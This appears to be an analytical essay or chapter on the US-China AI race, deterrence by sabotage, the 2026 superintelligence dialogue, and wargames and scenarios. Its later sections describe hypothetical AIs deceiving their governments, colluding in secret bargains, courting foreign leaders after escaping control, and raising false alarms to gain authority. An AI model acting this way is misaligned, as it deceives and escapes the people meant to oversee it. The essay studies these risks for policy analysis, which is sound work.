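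By this evidence the American government was pursuing market share and military advantage in 2025 more than superintelligence. An analyst in Beijing would have trouble relying on that, because from outside a private programme that the president applauds looks much like a national one. American companies were spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres, several with the declared aim of building AGI, and the president had announced Stargate, a 500-billion-dollar private project to build more.

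### What Beijing plans and what its companies promise

American alarm dates from 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. Later Chinese documents are more modest. Transformer reports that the AI+ Initiative, China's fullest national strategy, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The initiative aims to spread AI through industry to help the economy and cope with an ageing population. The five-year plan released in March 2026 mentions only that China will "explore development paths" for general AI. The government's top economic planners have compared AI to the steam engine and electricity, which transformed economies without giving one country control over the others.

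In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation, three days after the United States published its plan to win the AI race. Xi Jinping's government presents itself as the side asking for rules.

Some Chinese companies are more ambitious than their government. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have said they want to build AGI, and in September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, presented a roadmap that went beyond AGI to superintelligence. But these companies have fewer resources than their American rivals. Zhipu has raised about 2 billion dollars in all, while Microsoft alone has put 13 billion into OpenAI. Several prominent Chinese scientists also doubt that ever larger language models will lead to AGI, and think a system would first need a body that can act in the physical world.

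Chinese scholars have themselves applied Herz's idea to the rivalry. In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, a commentary published by Tsinghua University, Xiao (2025) finds many elements of the security dilemma in the competition over AI. In Xiao's account, Washington saw China's industrial plans as a challenge to its leadership and responded with export controls and investment limits in the name of security, which Beijing took as an attempt to contain it and deny it legitimate progress. Xiao recommends that each side define a few areas where cooperation is impossible and then stop expanding them. This account is a little one-sided, since it presents the Chinese policies as economic initiatives that Americans found alarming and gives China's military build-up only half a sentence.

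### Is China racing to superintelligence?

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) think that China does not yet appear to be racing. They see neither the secrecy nor the tight control of technology that marked the nuclear arms race, and nothing in China's public conduct that looks like an attempt to reach superintelligence first. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, who concludes that the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". According to a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), a race needs at least two competitors trying to win, and the real race to AGI is among companies based mostly in the United States.

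Transformer notes that the Chinese state has made no concerted move to pool the country's computing power, which any serious state project to build AGI would need. This is the strongest evidence that China has no such project. Official documents could conceal one, but a long pattern of spending is harder to fake, just as the wartime output of German physicists was.

These sources overlap, because Transformer's article draws on a paper that its author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh, and Rendall and colleagues rely on his work too. China's restraint may reflect a shortage of chips more than a lack of interest. Kwan Yee Ng, of the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, says that a strategy of spreading AI widely suits a country with strong industry and plenty of data. Such a country might change its strategy if it had more computing power. The evidence is good that the Chinese government was not running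 a crash programme by the spring of 2026, but much weaker on whether it would start one if it could.

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), writing for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, argue in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* that China wants power in order to overturn the present world order, and that it plans to invade Taiwan. They believe China supports international rules on AI because it intends to cheat while Americans obey, and because it is behind and would gain if everyone else slowed down. They cite Germany's evasion of the Treaty of Versailles and Soviet breaches of arms treaties. They recommend denying China chips, software and talent, and going "as quickly as possible".

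This is the deterrence model applied to AI. But the evidence for it concerns China's ambitions in general. A government could want Taiwan, break trade agreements and copy American models without trying to build superintelligence. Dodge and Hochberg themselves describe China as behind in the most advanced models and the hardware to run them. Rendall and colleagues could be right about the race even if Dodge and Hochberg are right about China's ambitions. China would then fit Glaser's category of states that are both greedy and insecure, and American haste would frighten it without making it less ambitious.

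### Who promoted the race, and why

Transformer describes how American companies used the fear of China. It cites a New Yorker report that in 2017 Sam Altman told intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". In 2018, when senators questioned Mark Zuckerberg about a privacy scandal, he warned that restrictions on American companies would let Chinese ones pull ahead.

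Others who warned about China also stood to gain. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was outspending the United States on AI, and his company won a Defense Department deal worth $249 million. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published a widely read essay calling for a trillion-dollar effort to beat China, and soon afterwards started a hedge fund that invests in energy, chips and data centres. Also in 2024, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website aimed at Californians, which carried the claim that a bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI".

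A claim can be true even if the people making it benefit from it. Szilard wanted money for uranium research when he helped to warn Roosevelt about Germany, but he also believed the warning. Companies also profit from the opposite claim, as Nvidia does when it argues that America wins by selling its chips abroad. Transformer has an interest too, since its main funder, formerly called Open Philanthropy, also paid for some of the research centres that shaped the Biden administration's thinking about AGI, as the article discloses. Still, the history shows that officials heard the warning mostly from people who stood to benefit from it, and had few independent sources on China to check it against.

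Arbel and Tokson, Ó hÉigeartaigh, and Rendall and colleagues all worry that talk of a race could set off a spiral that produces one. There is little evidence that this has already happened, but one incident shows how it might. Samm Sacks, an American analyst of Chinese technology policy, was at an AI conference in Shanghai when Washington released its Action Plan. A Chinese participant remarked that the plan's opening line made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. If those people lose the argument, Americans who predicted that China would race will appear to have been right.

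### From building an AI to relying on one

A race to build AI pushes governments toward trusting the result, though it doesn't force them to. It leaves less time for testing, so the builders of the winning system understand it poorly. A lead is also temporary and benefits only a government that uses it. Arbel and Tokson point out that OpenAI released its first "reasoning" model, which works through a problem before answering, in September 2024, and that the Chinese company DeepSeek had a comparable one four months later. A government that expects to be ahead for only four months will be reluctant to spend a year on checks.

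When Pete Hegseth, the American defence secretary, ordered AI into a range of military systems, he described military AI as a race that speed would win and said that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is the match between what an AI pursues and what its users want. In the terms of the coalition game, he ranked the harm from abstaining above the takeover risk. He may have been right about the systems he had in mind, which were far from able to take over a country. But the same reasoning would also justify enlisting a much more dangerous system, since it sets no point at which imperfect alignment becomes too risky.

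In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude Code tool to carry out 80 to 90 per cent of a spying campaign by itself. The campaign targeted about 30 organisations and breached roughly four. The hackers relied on an AI made in the rival country, by a company that could detect what they were doing, and evidently thought the speed was worth the risk.

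Analysts also rely on AI. Dodge and Hochberg state that Claude largely wrote their article's section on the state of play in AI, working from ideas generated in a conversation with one of them. That section contains much of their case that nobody could verify an agreement with China. Dodge and Hochberg edited the section, and there is no reason to think that Claude slanted it. This is still a small example of an AI system helping one side form its picture of the other, in an article that urges that side to hurry.

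An AI with goals of its own might approach governments before they approach it. Rendall and colleagues quote the researcher Lukas Gloor's suggestion that a superintelligent system could send copies of its code to foreign governments with "little to lose and a lot to gain", and promise to help them dominate the world. Dupleix similarly sought out a client when he offered Murtaza Ali the Carnatic. A government that suspected its rival of receiving such an offer would have a new reason to accept one itself.

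### Restraint, because the race defeats itself

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the case for racing fails on its own premises. Those who want the United States to race assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, even over countries with nuclear weapons. But if so, other nuclear powers would see an American project as a threat to their existence and might attack it before it was finished. Katzke and Futerman consider three ways the United States might avoid such an attack and find all of them poor. Its rivals might not have realised what superintelligence means, but then the United States would have no one to race. It might hide the project, but the data centres, power supply and researchers would be hard to conceal. Or its rivals might expect to win themselves, which implies a race so close that nobody has time for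 safety.

If rivals can steal the work through espionage, the project gives them superintelligence too, and if they can't, they have more reason to attack. A state that survived these dangers would still have to control a system more powerful than any army, and its citizens would have to trust the few people in charge of it.

Katzke and Futerman illustrate the pull towards racing with a numerical example. Suppose the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one and, if it holds back, a 20 per cent chance that China will build one. If it considers the two outcomes equally bad, it will build. The suspicion threshold here is 10 per cent, so an inspection system that brought the American estimate of the chance of a Chinese project below that would reverse the decision.

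They also describe the situation as a trust dilemma, another name for Jervis's Stag Hunt. On the reading that fits their argument, their illustrative payoffs are 10 to each side if both hold back, 1 to each if both race, and 2 to a lone racer whose rival gets nothing. With those figures, a state should hold back unless it thinks its rival is more than 89 per cent likely to race. The two thresholds are so far apart because the second set of payoffs makes winning alone hardly better than losing together. Which threshold applies depends on whether leaders see victory that way. Roussel and colleagues' game, in which the two sides can end up in any of four worlds, depends on the same judgement.

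Katzke and Futerman's argument works only against people who accept its premise, and the political scientist James Fearon does not. In a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, he argues that even a very advanced AI could not reliably disarm a nuclear power, which could respond with decoys, systems cut off from any network, and other ways to deliver its weapons. If he is right, a country that fell behind would survive, so it could wait to see what its rival did. But a government that races for ordinary commercial and military gains, as Washington officially does, would still have no reason to stop.

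Verification is the other weak point. Katzke and Futerman believe inspectors could find a superintelligence project because it would stand out from civilian AI. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the same collection as Fearon, think AI is poorly suited to arms control because its civilian and military uses are so entangled that inspectors would have to examine a country's military and economic secrets. Dodge and Hochberg observe that the same model can draft a legal brief and a fraudulent email, which leaves inspectors nothing to count. The largest training runs would probably be visible because they use so much power, so an agreement on building AI would be easier to check than one on enlisting it. But Rendall and colleagues expect even limits on building to weaken as better algorithms let developers manage with ordinary hardware.

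Vaynman and Volpe propose that leading states and companies form a "cartel" to keep military AI distinguishable, for example through watermarks or separate hardware. This would restore a little of the visible difference between threatening and harmless preparations that Jervis wanted. Rendall and colleagues favour a step that needs no agreement, in which a country that learns how to keep AI under control shares the method with its rivals. Nobody gains if a rival loses control of its own system. The United States did something similar during the Cold War, when it shared information with the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

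### Deterrence by threat of sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, proposed with Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that states should deter each other from seeking a monopoly on superintelligence. They named the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that saw its rival bidding for dominance would sabotage the project, at first through cyberattacks and as a last resort by striking data centres. The threat of sabotage would lead each side to hold back. Schmidt, a former head of Google, had chaired the national commission that warned of China's progress in 2021. Wang had taken out a newspaper advertisement in January 2025 telling Trump that America must win the "AI War".

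Their proposal responds to the danger that officials in an AI race might accept a double-digit risk of losing control rather than fall behind. They give this warning in a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, recalling the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red." The threat of sabotage is meant to make that gamble pointless, and it requires neither trust nor a treaty.

Critics doubt the threat would work, including Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney in their reply, *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. David Abecassis, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, set out changes the scheme would need to meet the conditions for deterrence. Rendall and colleagues find it unclear whether cyberattacks could stop a project, and hard to imagine either country going to war with a nuclear power over activity that looks harmless. They think leaders might take the risk if the rival's AI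 were clearly improving itself very quickly, but by then it might be too late.

Karl Mueller, writing in the same collection as Fearon, raises the problem of attribution. Much sabotage would be covert, and a state can't retaliate against an attacker it can't identify. It can protect itself by hardening and concealing its data centres, but the other side then knows less about its work and becomes more suspicious. States must also decide what would trigger sabotage, and an ordinary training run might look the same as a bid for dominance. The coalition game showed that a threat tied to unreliable intelligence can provoke what it is meant to prevent.

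In April 2026 Anthropic reported that its Mythos model had found thousands of previously unknown security flaws in major operating systems and browsers. An AI of that kind may soon be a government's best tool for sabotaging a rival's AI projects. If so, a policy of sabotage meant to stop one state from building a dangerous AI would give every state a reason to use one.

### The superintelligence dialogue

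By the autumn of 2026 the two governments had begun to talk about AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who had written that spring that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other nation set the global standard, became the main American voice for the talks. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported exchanges during trade consultations in September. A few days later Trump received Xi in Washington. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House announced that the two leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". They also agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents and on a dialogue, which *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported was to meet by November.

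In a speech on 10 November, quoted in Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. He described the incident channel as something they were still establishing. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reported that the two sides would advance the dialogue in Shenzhen. Trump and Xi met there for about an hour on 19 November, within the deadline, but it is unclear whether officials also held a separate session of the dialogue.

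Bessent announced the clearest result the next day. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes him telling CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that people should always take part in military decisions and that superintelligence "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". The Chinese account is vaguer. In Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi calls for the two countries to guard against AI's risks together and ensure that it "always remains under human control". BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the leaders discussed superintelligence without discussing its definition. A threat to sabotage a rival's superintelligence would be hard to apply without a settled definition.

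The promise about military decisions goes further than an earlier understanding between Xi and Joe Biden, which covered only the use of nuclear weapons. It is also one of the few government commitments that bear on enlistment, because it limits the authority an AI may receive. Neither side can check whether the other is keeping it. The published wording also does not rule out a commander approving an AI's targets with no time to examine them, since the commander is still taking part in the decision.

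The incident channel could prove more useful. If the AI agents that escaped OpenAI's control in July had broken into a Chinese ministry, Beijing might reasonably have taken the intrusion for an American attack. A prompt warning might prevent that mistake. But a government caught spying would also have reason to blame a runaway AI, so the warning would need to come with evidence, such as records the other side could examine.

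Neither government relaxed its other precautions. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and two Chinese ministries objected. Dodge and Hochberg had asked for such controls, and Xiao had blamed measures like these for China's mistrust. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had abruptly resigned over a scandal involving an alleged Chinese spy. Trump told Xi that their countries would never have a problem as long as the two of them were in charge. They expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

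## Exercises and scenarios in which both sides turn to the AI

Trump and Xi can promise to keep people in charge of military decisions, but nobody has yet seen how a government responds when it hears that its rival has broken such a promise. Researchers have tried to find out through exercises in which people play presidents, ministers and company heads, and in one case through a written month-by-month scenario. These exercises and the scenario come closer to pre-emptive enlistment than anything in the historical record, though a game's designer decides much of what can happen in it.

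### Forty-three games of Intelligence Rising

Intelligence Rising grew out of an exercise that researchers in Oxford and Cambridge first tried in 2017. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues drew lessons from 43 games that three of them ran between September 2020 and July 2024.

Two teams play the governments of the United States and China, and two play technology companies such as Microsoft and Tencent. Each turn covers two years, and in it every team chooses two political moves and decides where to direct its AI research. Teams commit to their choices before they see what the others have done, as the coalitions do in the worked example, and they may keep some moves secret. Most games end when someone deploys an AI powerful enough to change society as deeply as farming or the steam engine did. A dice roll then determines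 whether that AI is safe.

When the companies did their research in public, they almost always raced each other. Theft of AI models or research secrets was one of the most common events, and the victims often didn't discover it until near the end of the exercise. Most teams behaved well in public but were devious in private. One team, playing Microsoft, signed a treaty not to advance AI until all the safety research was complete, then kept advancing it in secret.

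Teams agreed to slow down or to build the AI jointly in only a few games. After such an agreement, the facilitator privately asks each team whether it will keep its word, and makes cheating harder if the teams have put effort into verification. Usually at least one team with large research capacity cheats. No team in any of the 43 games delayed deploying its most advanced AI because of an imminent safety concern, although the facilitators offered that choice in almost every game.

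In quite a few games, the side in second place attacked the leader to stop it from finishing its AI. Gruetzemacher and colleagues think the runner-up feels justified because, without an earlier promise about what the winner will do, it sees the leader's AI as a threat to its existence. They now believe that a good ending often requires a guarantee that every state will keep its independence and values, whoever builds the AI first. The spiral model recommends this kind of reassurance, which addresses a fear that would remain even if everyone were sure the AI was safe. They don't know how to stop a winner from breaking the guarantee.

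The facilitators also noticed that a rival's growing army did less damage to stability than its growing hacking ability. They suggest this may be because armies grow in public, while hacking ability often grows in secret. This fits Jervis's point about preparations that others can see and recognise.

More than one team often finished the most advanced AI in the last turn. Each rolled dice for its own system, and a single failure ruined the ending for everybody. The coalitions in the worked example would be more cautious under this rule. If each could enlist a different AI with an independent 50 per cent chance of taking over, the takeover risk when both enlisted would be 75 per cent instead of 60, and the north's suspicion threshold would rise from 25 per cent to 40. The players had a similar reason for restraint, but most of them deployed their AI anyway.

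Nobody plays the AI in Intelligence Rising, so it can't offer to help the losing side or lie about the winning one. The game therefore tests how rivals race to develop AI more than whether they enlist it. Some of its results also follow from its rules. The designers made AI progress faster in the game than they expected it to be in reality, and they had governments fall behind the companies unless the governments planned ahead.

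The three people who ran the games had also designed them, and they drew their conclusions largely from memory, with written forms for only 17 of the 43 games. Five games took place at effective altruism conferences, where worry about AI is common. Those players may not be representative, but a habit of cheating is more troubling among people who worry about AI. Players also risked only embarrassment by cheating in an afternoon's game, so they may have cheated more readily than they would with real stakes.

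### A pause that worked and a pause that failed

The AI Futures Project, a research group that writes forecasts and scenarios about advanced AI, runs tabletop exercises in which one player acts as the AI. That player draws the AI's goals from a range of harmful, benign and mixed possibilities. One participant has published notes on two of these exercises without naming the other players.

In the first exercise, the American government understood the danger much better than the participant expects the real one to. It led an international agreement to pause AI development for as long as possible, and the humans won easily. In the second, China had that understanding and considered both an AI takeover and American dominance unacceptable. The other players behaved much as the participant would expect in reality, and the AIs won easily.

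The participant attributes the difference to what each country could expect if talks failed. The United States had more computing power, so without a deal it would probably win the race, though with some risk of a takeover. China therefore had reason to accept almost any pause that left it a share of the future. When China wanted the pause, it had nothing to offer an American government that was ahead and did not fear a takeover. It could not even persuade Brazil, an economic partner, to support its proposal, because Brazil was afraid to oppose the United States.

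In the second exercise, the United States would have enlisted the AI whether or not China held back, just as the ambitious south would have done so whatever the north promised. Evidence about the AI itself might have changed the American decision. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, thought China could have pushed harder for an early deal. China had little time, because the exercise began about nine months before superintelligence arrived.

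The AIs used every conflict between humans to advance their own goals. The participant came to think that, once AI is capable enough, everyone of any strategic importance will need an AI adviser. This would be pre-emptive enlistment on a small scale, since a minister without an adviser would face rivals who have one. The advice also changed what people wanted. Some of the humans rewrote the document governing the AI's behavior to bring it closer to the AI's own values.

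In his comparison with European colonisers, Alexander suggests that all the copies of one developer's model might act as a single faction. According to the notes, copies with different instructions often came into conflict in the second exercise. But the copies in one company's data centres had much the same instructions, and the five largest groups of AIs held about 90 per cent of the world's computing power, money and access to powerful people.

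Two exercises and one player's notes are limited evidence. The organisers decided in advance which government would be wise, so the results don't show how likely a government is to be wise. The player also doubted that real AIs would be as persuasive as those in the game. Still, the exercises suggest that the same concern about takeover has much more effect in the country that is ahead.

### Whom to blame for an attack

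*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-hour exercise that RAND researchers ran four times over two months, beginning in the spring of 2025. The players acted as the senior officials who advise the American president on national security. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former government officials and the rest were analysts.

In the first turn, a cyberattack seizes vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States and kills 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. The players discuss what the president should do. In the second turn, set a week later, they learn that AI agents beyond anyone's control carried out the attack and are spreading through networks around the world.

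The players' advice depended on whom they blamed. If China had launched the attack, they considered it an act of war that required a forceful response, including moves to forestall China around Taiwan. If terrorists had done it, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI had done it, they thought the United States would have to work with China quickly to lock down networks before the AI spread. They saw that these responses were incompatible, because the United States couldn't mobilise against China in the Taiwan Strait while asking for its close cooperation.

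A faction that hears a rumour that its rival has enlisted an AI is in much the same position as these players in their first turn. The players looked for measures that would be right whoever was guilty, such as strengthening the defences of vital systems and isolating data centres that the attacker might have reached. Glaser gives similar advice to a government that can't tell a frightened rival from a greedy one, since good defences work against both.

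Nobody played China, so the exercise can't show whether Beijing would have accepted an offer to cooperate. The researchers also told the players the truth about the attack after one simulated week, which real leaders could not count on. The players asked for a way to analyse such attacks quickly, and many noted that most people with the necessary skills work for private companies. Those companies increasingly rely on their own AI systems, so a government trying to find out whether an AI or a rival state had attacked it might have to depend on an AI's analysis.

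### A story about what the other side's decision meant

The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a story of about 6,000 words set mostly in 2027, follows such a government through a crisis. Its events depend on how two governments interpret each other while AIs advise them both.

At the start, three American companies are within about a month of one another, and a Chinese company, DeepCent, is more than six months behind. By September the leading American company, OpenBrain, has built an AI called Agent-4, which is better than any human at AI research and has long-term goals opposed to those of its makers. Chinese hackers steal a copy, which suits Agent-4. At DeepCent, an AI called Deep-1 already runs most of the company's work. It also has its own goals, and the two AIs decide to work together.

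In October a whistleblower leaks a memo in which OpenBrain researchers set out their suspicions of Agent-4. The president orders Agent-4 and Elara-3, an AI built by the rival company Elaris Labs, to assess each other. Elara-3 is loyal and reaches the right conclusion, but the human experts can't be sure which AI to believe. The White House decides it can't keep running an AI that is "more likely than not to be misaligned", meaning its goals differ from those its makers intended, and has OpenBrain shut Agent-4 down.

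The United States loses its lead by shutting down Agent-4. A government bent on dominance would be unlikely to switch off its best AI, so the shutdown looks like a costly signal, and it might have reassured Beijing. But Chinese researchers rely on Deep-1 to help interpret the American findings, and Deep-1 encourages them to doubt the results. Most of the experts remain uncertain but lean towards thinking that Agent-4 is the more trustworthy of the two AIs. On this view, Washington got rid of Agent-4 because it would not serve American ambitions. Chinese leaders find this easy to believe because they already thought the United States wanted to dominate the world. DeepCent still freezes its copies of Agent-4, partly as a precaution and partly because its own improved model, Deep-2, is now nearly as good.

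Washington does not know that China ever had Agent-4. American intelligence sees only that DeepCent's AI has improved enormously in less than two months. The president decides there is no time left to deliberate and forces the sale of most of OpenBrain's computing power to Elaris Labs, where more than 300,000 automated researchers work day and night on Elara-3. Each government has reacted to something real but mistaken its cause. Neither knows what the other has seen, a condition Acemoglu and Wolitzky call misunderstanding.

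In November Agent-4, now beyond anyone's control, approaches the leaders of several dozen other countries. This fits Lukas Gloor's suggestion that a powerful AI might court governments with little to lose. Agent-4 concedes that the leaders are right not to trust it completely, but tells them to trust the United States even less. It offers them technology that would let them match the Americans for a while, and says they can watch what it does and switch it off. It also argues for enlisting it pre-emptively, since countries that refuse will soon fall behind those that accept.

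The Americans respond by threatening trade restrictions against any country that uses Agent-4. They also open their own data centres to foreign inspectors, give close allies a vote on the gravest decisions, and set aside 15 per cent of their AI computing power for countries that accept inspections. The closest allies and a number of other countries accept at once. More than a dozen, including Russia, Iran, Brazil, India and Pakistan, refuse because the offer would leave them dependent on Washington. These countries use Agent-4 for minor tasks at first, and as tension rises many countries let it aim their drones and missiles.

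On 4 December, Iranian drones hit an Elaris data centre in the United Arab Emirates, and Russia and China warn that they might use nuclear weapons if the Americans continue. Agent-4 and Deep-2 have been hoping for a war that would weaken human defences enough for them to take over, although they put their chances at only 10 per cent. Elara-3 persuades the American leaders to avoid one, and the United States destroys much of Iran's drone force but goes no further.

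Agent-4 and Deep-2 then negotiate directly with Elara-3. They agree to leave the earth alone in return for three-quarters of the rest of the universe, and Elara-3 keeps a quarter for the United States and its allies. The three AIs design a fourth to enforce a public arms-control treaty and, secretly, their own bargain. Elara-3 reports the whole conversation to the White House, which accepts the deal. Agent-4 and Deep-2 mention only the treaty to the governments they advise. In later decades the Chinese government and other authoritarian regimes fall, and they learn too late that their own AIs had betrayed them.

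The story's outcome depends heavily on Elara-3's loyalty, and its author says he is more optimistic than his colleagues about making an AI loyal. He also chose the version in which the deal holds, partly because it was easier to work out than a world war. The middle of the story is more instructive, because Deep-1 succeeds with a modest deception that only has to make an explanation Chinese leaders already favoured seem a little more likely. A believer in deterrence could still object that the Americans' restraint after the drone strike works only because a loyal AI has correctly told them who was behind the strike.

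### The provocateur

An outsider can deepen a conflict even when both sides know what he wants. In *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict* (2012), Baliga and Sjöström added a third player to their model of two governments that distrust each other. According to Kellogg Insight's *A Strategy for Peace*, the idea came out of discussions about the September 11 attacks and the Iraq war. One of their examples is the Israeli politician Ariel Sharon's visit to the Temple Mount in Jerusalem in September 2000, which helped set off a Palestinian uprising.

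As in their earlier model, governments A and B each choose an aggressive or a peaceful action, and each knows only its own cost of aggression. The third player, the provocateur, also knows A's cost. Everyone knows that he wants A to be aggressive and B to be peaceful. His only move is to send a public message before the governments choose.

B listens to the provocateur because he speaks only when he stands to gain. He gains nothing by alarming B if A would attack anyway or would stay peaceful whatever happened. He therefore speaks only when A is a "weak moderate", a government that prefers peace but will turn aggressive if it expects aggression from B. B infers from a provocation that A is about to become aggressive out of fear, and prepares to fight. A knows this and does the same.

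The provocateur's silence also does harm, because B can infer from it that A is not a weak moderate. That rules out some governments that might have stayed peaceful, so B becomes more suspicious than if there had been no provocateur.

Suppose a government gains 10 by acting aggressively against a peaceful rival and loses 85 by staying peaceful against an aggressive one. Mutual peace is worth 0. Acting aggressively also carries a penalty for each government, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 95. The model then gives these chances.

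| | Without a provocateur | With a provocateur |
|---|---|---|
| A is aggressive | 50% | 81% |
| B is aggressive | 50% | 75% |
| Both stay peaceful | 25% | 5% |

The provocateur speaks in only about 14 per cent of cases. Every type of both governments, including the most warlike, would be better off without him.

The provocateur's method works only if one side's aggression gives the other more reason to be aggressive, as it does under the coalitions' original payoffs. In a game of Chicken, where a player holds back if he expects the other to attack, a pacifist has influence and a provocateur does not. The pacifist's public protest makes the rival bolder, which frightens his own government into backing down. If a second enlistment were dangerous enough to turn the coalition game into Chicken, an AI could no longer drive both sides to enlist it by alarming them, but a loud peace movement in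 the north might encourage the south to enlist.

Economists later had paid volunteers play this game with the same payoffs. The messages changed what people did, but not for the reason in the model, because they carried no hidden information about the other player. People still became more aggressive after an aggressive message and more peaceful after a peaceful one. A peaceful message had at least as much effect coming from a provocateur as from a peacemaker. The volunteers apparently used the message to predict what the other player would do and took little account of the sender's interest. An adviser who wanted peace could use the same weakness to calm both sides.

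An AI advising the northern coalition could know its leaders as well as the provocateur knows A, since it reads their papers and answers their questions. Unlike the provocateur, it could also give them false evidence about the south in private. In Operation RYAN, KGB officers sent alarming reports because Moscow expected them. An AI that gained access and authority whenever its users felt threatened would have a stronger motive than those officers to raise alarm.

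The north could protect itself by considering how often the AI would raise false alarms. As with the intelligence report in the worked example, the AI's claim that the south has enlisted it should push the northern leaders over their threshold only if they think false alarms are rare. But these leaders also think the AI has at least an even chance of seizing power if they enlist it, so they can hardly be confident that it would be honest about the one thing that would persuade them to do so.

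### How persuasive and how warlike the advisers are

The AI advisers in these scenarios have to be persuasive. In a June 2026 preprint, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues reported that AI out-argued champion debaters and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations. This makes the AI Futures participant's doubt about persuasive AIs look less reassuring. A head of government may still be harder to persuade than a donor, because a donation is a small decision and a leader has rival advisers, old convictions and time to check what they are told. However, Deep-1 did not have to convert anyone, and an AI needs much less skill to help people believe what they already suspect than to outperform professional canvassers.

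An AI adviser might also push its users towards conflict even if it has no goals of its own. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera and colleagues had language models run eight imaginary countries. All five models they tested escalated in ways that were hard to predict. The countries tended to fall into arms races, and in rare cases one of them used nuclear weapons. Some models justified their choices by citing the need for deterrence or the advantage of striking first.

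In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne, a professor at King's College London, set three newer models against each other in 21 games, with each model playing the leader of a nuclear power. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, those meant for the battlefield, in 95 per cent of the games. Threats provoked a harsher response more often than they made the other side give way, as the spiral model of conflict would predict. No AI model chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw, even when losing badly.

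The models in these exercises had nothing to lose in a nuclear war, and they learned about nuclear crises partly from writers who find escalation more interesting than patience. Leaders can also ignore an AI's advice. But if two rival leaders consult similar models in a crisis, each may be told that the other is likely to escalate, and each would then be right to expect escalation from a rival who follows the advice.

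### Why the exercises may mislead

Players in a tabletop exercise know its premise, and this shapes how they act. Someone playing an AI with harmful goals will look for ways to exploit human quarrels because the role calls for it. Someone playing a president in an exercise about rogue AI is unlikely to expect a routine diplomatic outcome, and a president who waits leaves the other players with nothing to do. Real leaders have usually held back, which is why Reiter could identify only three pre-emptive wars.

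Kokotajlo found the story's rapid upheaval and grand treaty "a bit too fast and a bit too optimistic", but he took the story seriously because such things happen quite often in the project's exercises. However, he and his colleague Eli Lifland helped choose the story's events, and his own group runs the exercises. The agreement between the story and the exercises is therefore weak confirmation, like the Czechoslovak service's backing for the KGB's alarm. The story's author was surprised at how closely his ending resembled that of *AI 2027*, the project's earlier scenario, and could not say whether this was a fact about the world or a failure of his imagination.

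One reader of the story objected that it gives the American government and public too much credit. He thought people would forget a leaked memo about a disloyal AI within a day, as they do other news. If so, the spiral in the story might never start, because Washington would not shut the AI down and Beijing would have nothing to misread. That outcome would still be worrying, because the disloyal AI would keep working for the Americans.

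The most hopeful objection is that an AI caught deceiving one side could bring both together. The RAND players turned towards China once they knew that a rogue AI had attacked them. Neither the north nor the south can prove that it has never enlisted the AI, but they can compare what the AI told them. If it has told each coalition that the other enlisted it first, and neither has, the comparison would expose the lie.

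In the story, the Americans publish much of their evidence against Agent-4, but this unites no one. Beijing takes it for a manoeuvre, and more than a dozen governments then accept help from an AI that admits they have reason to distrust it, because they distrust Washington more. When a rival warns a faction about its AI, the faction will suspect the warning as it suspects everything else he says, because he would gain if it gave the AI up. The south would need to examine the records itself, with its own experts and without the AI's help.
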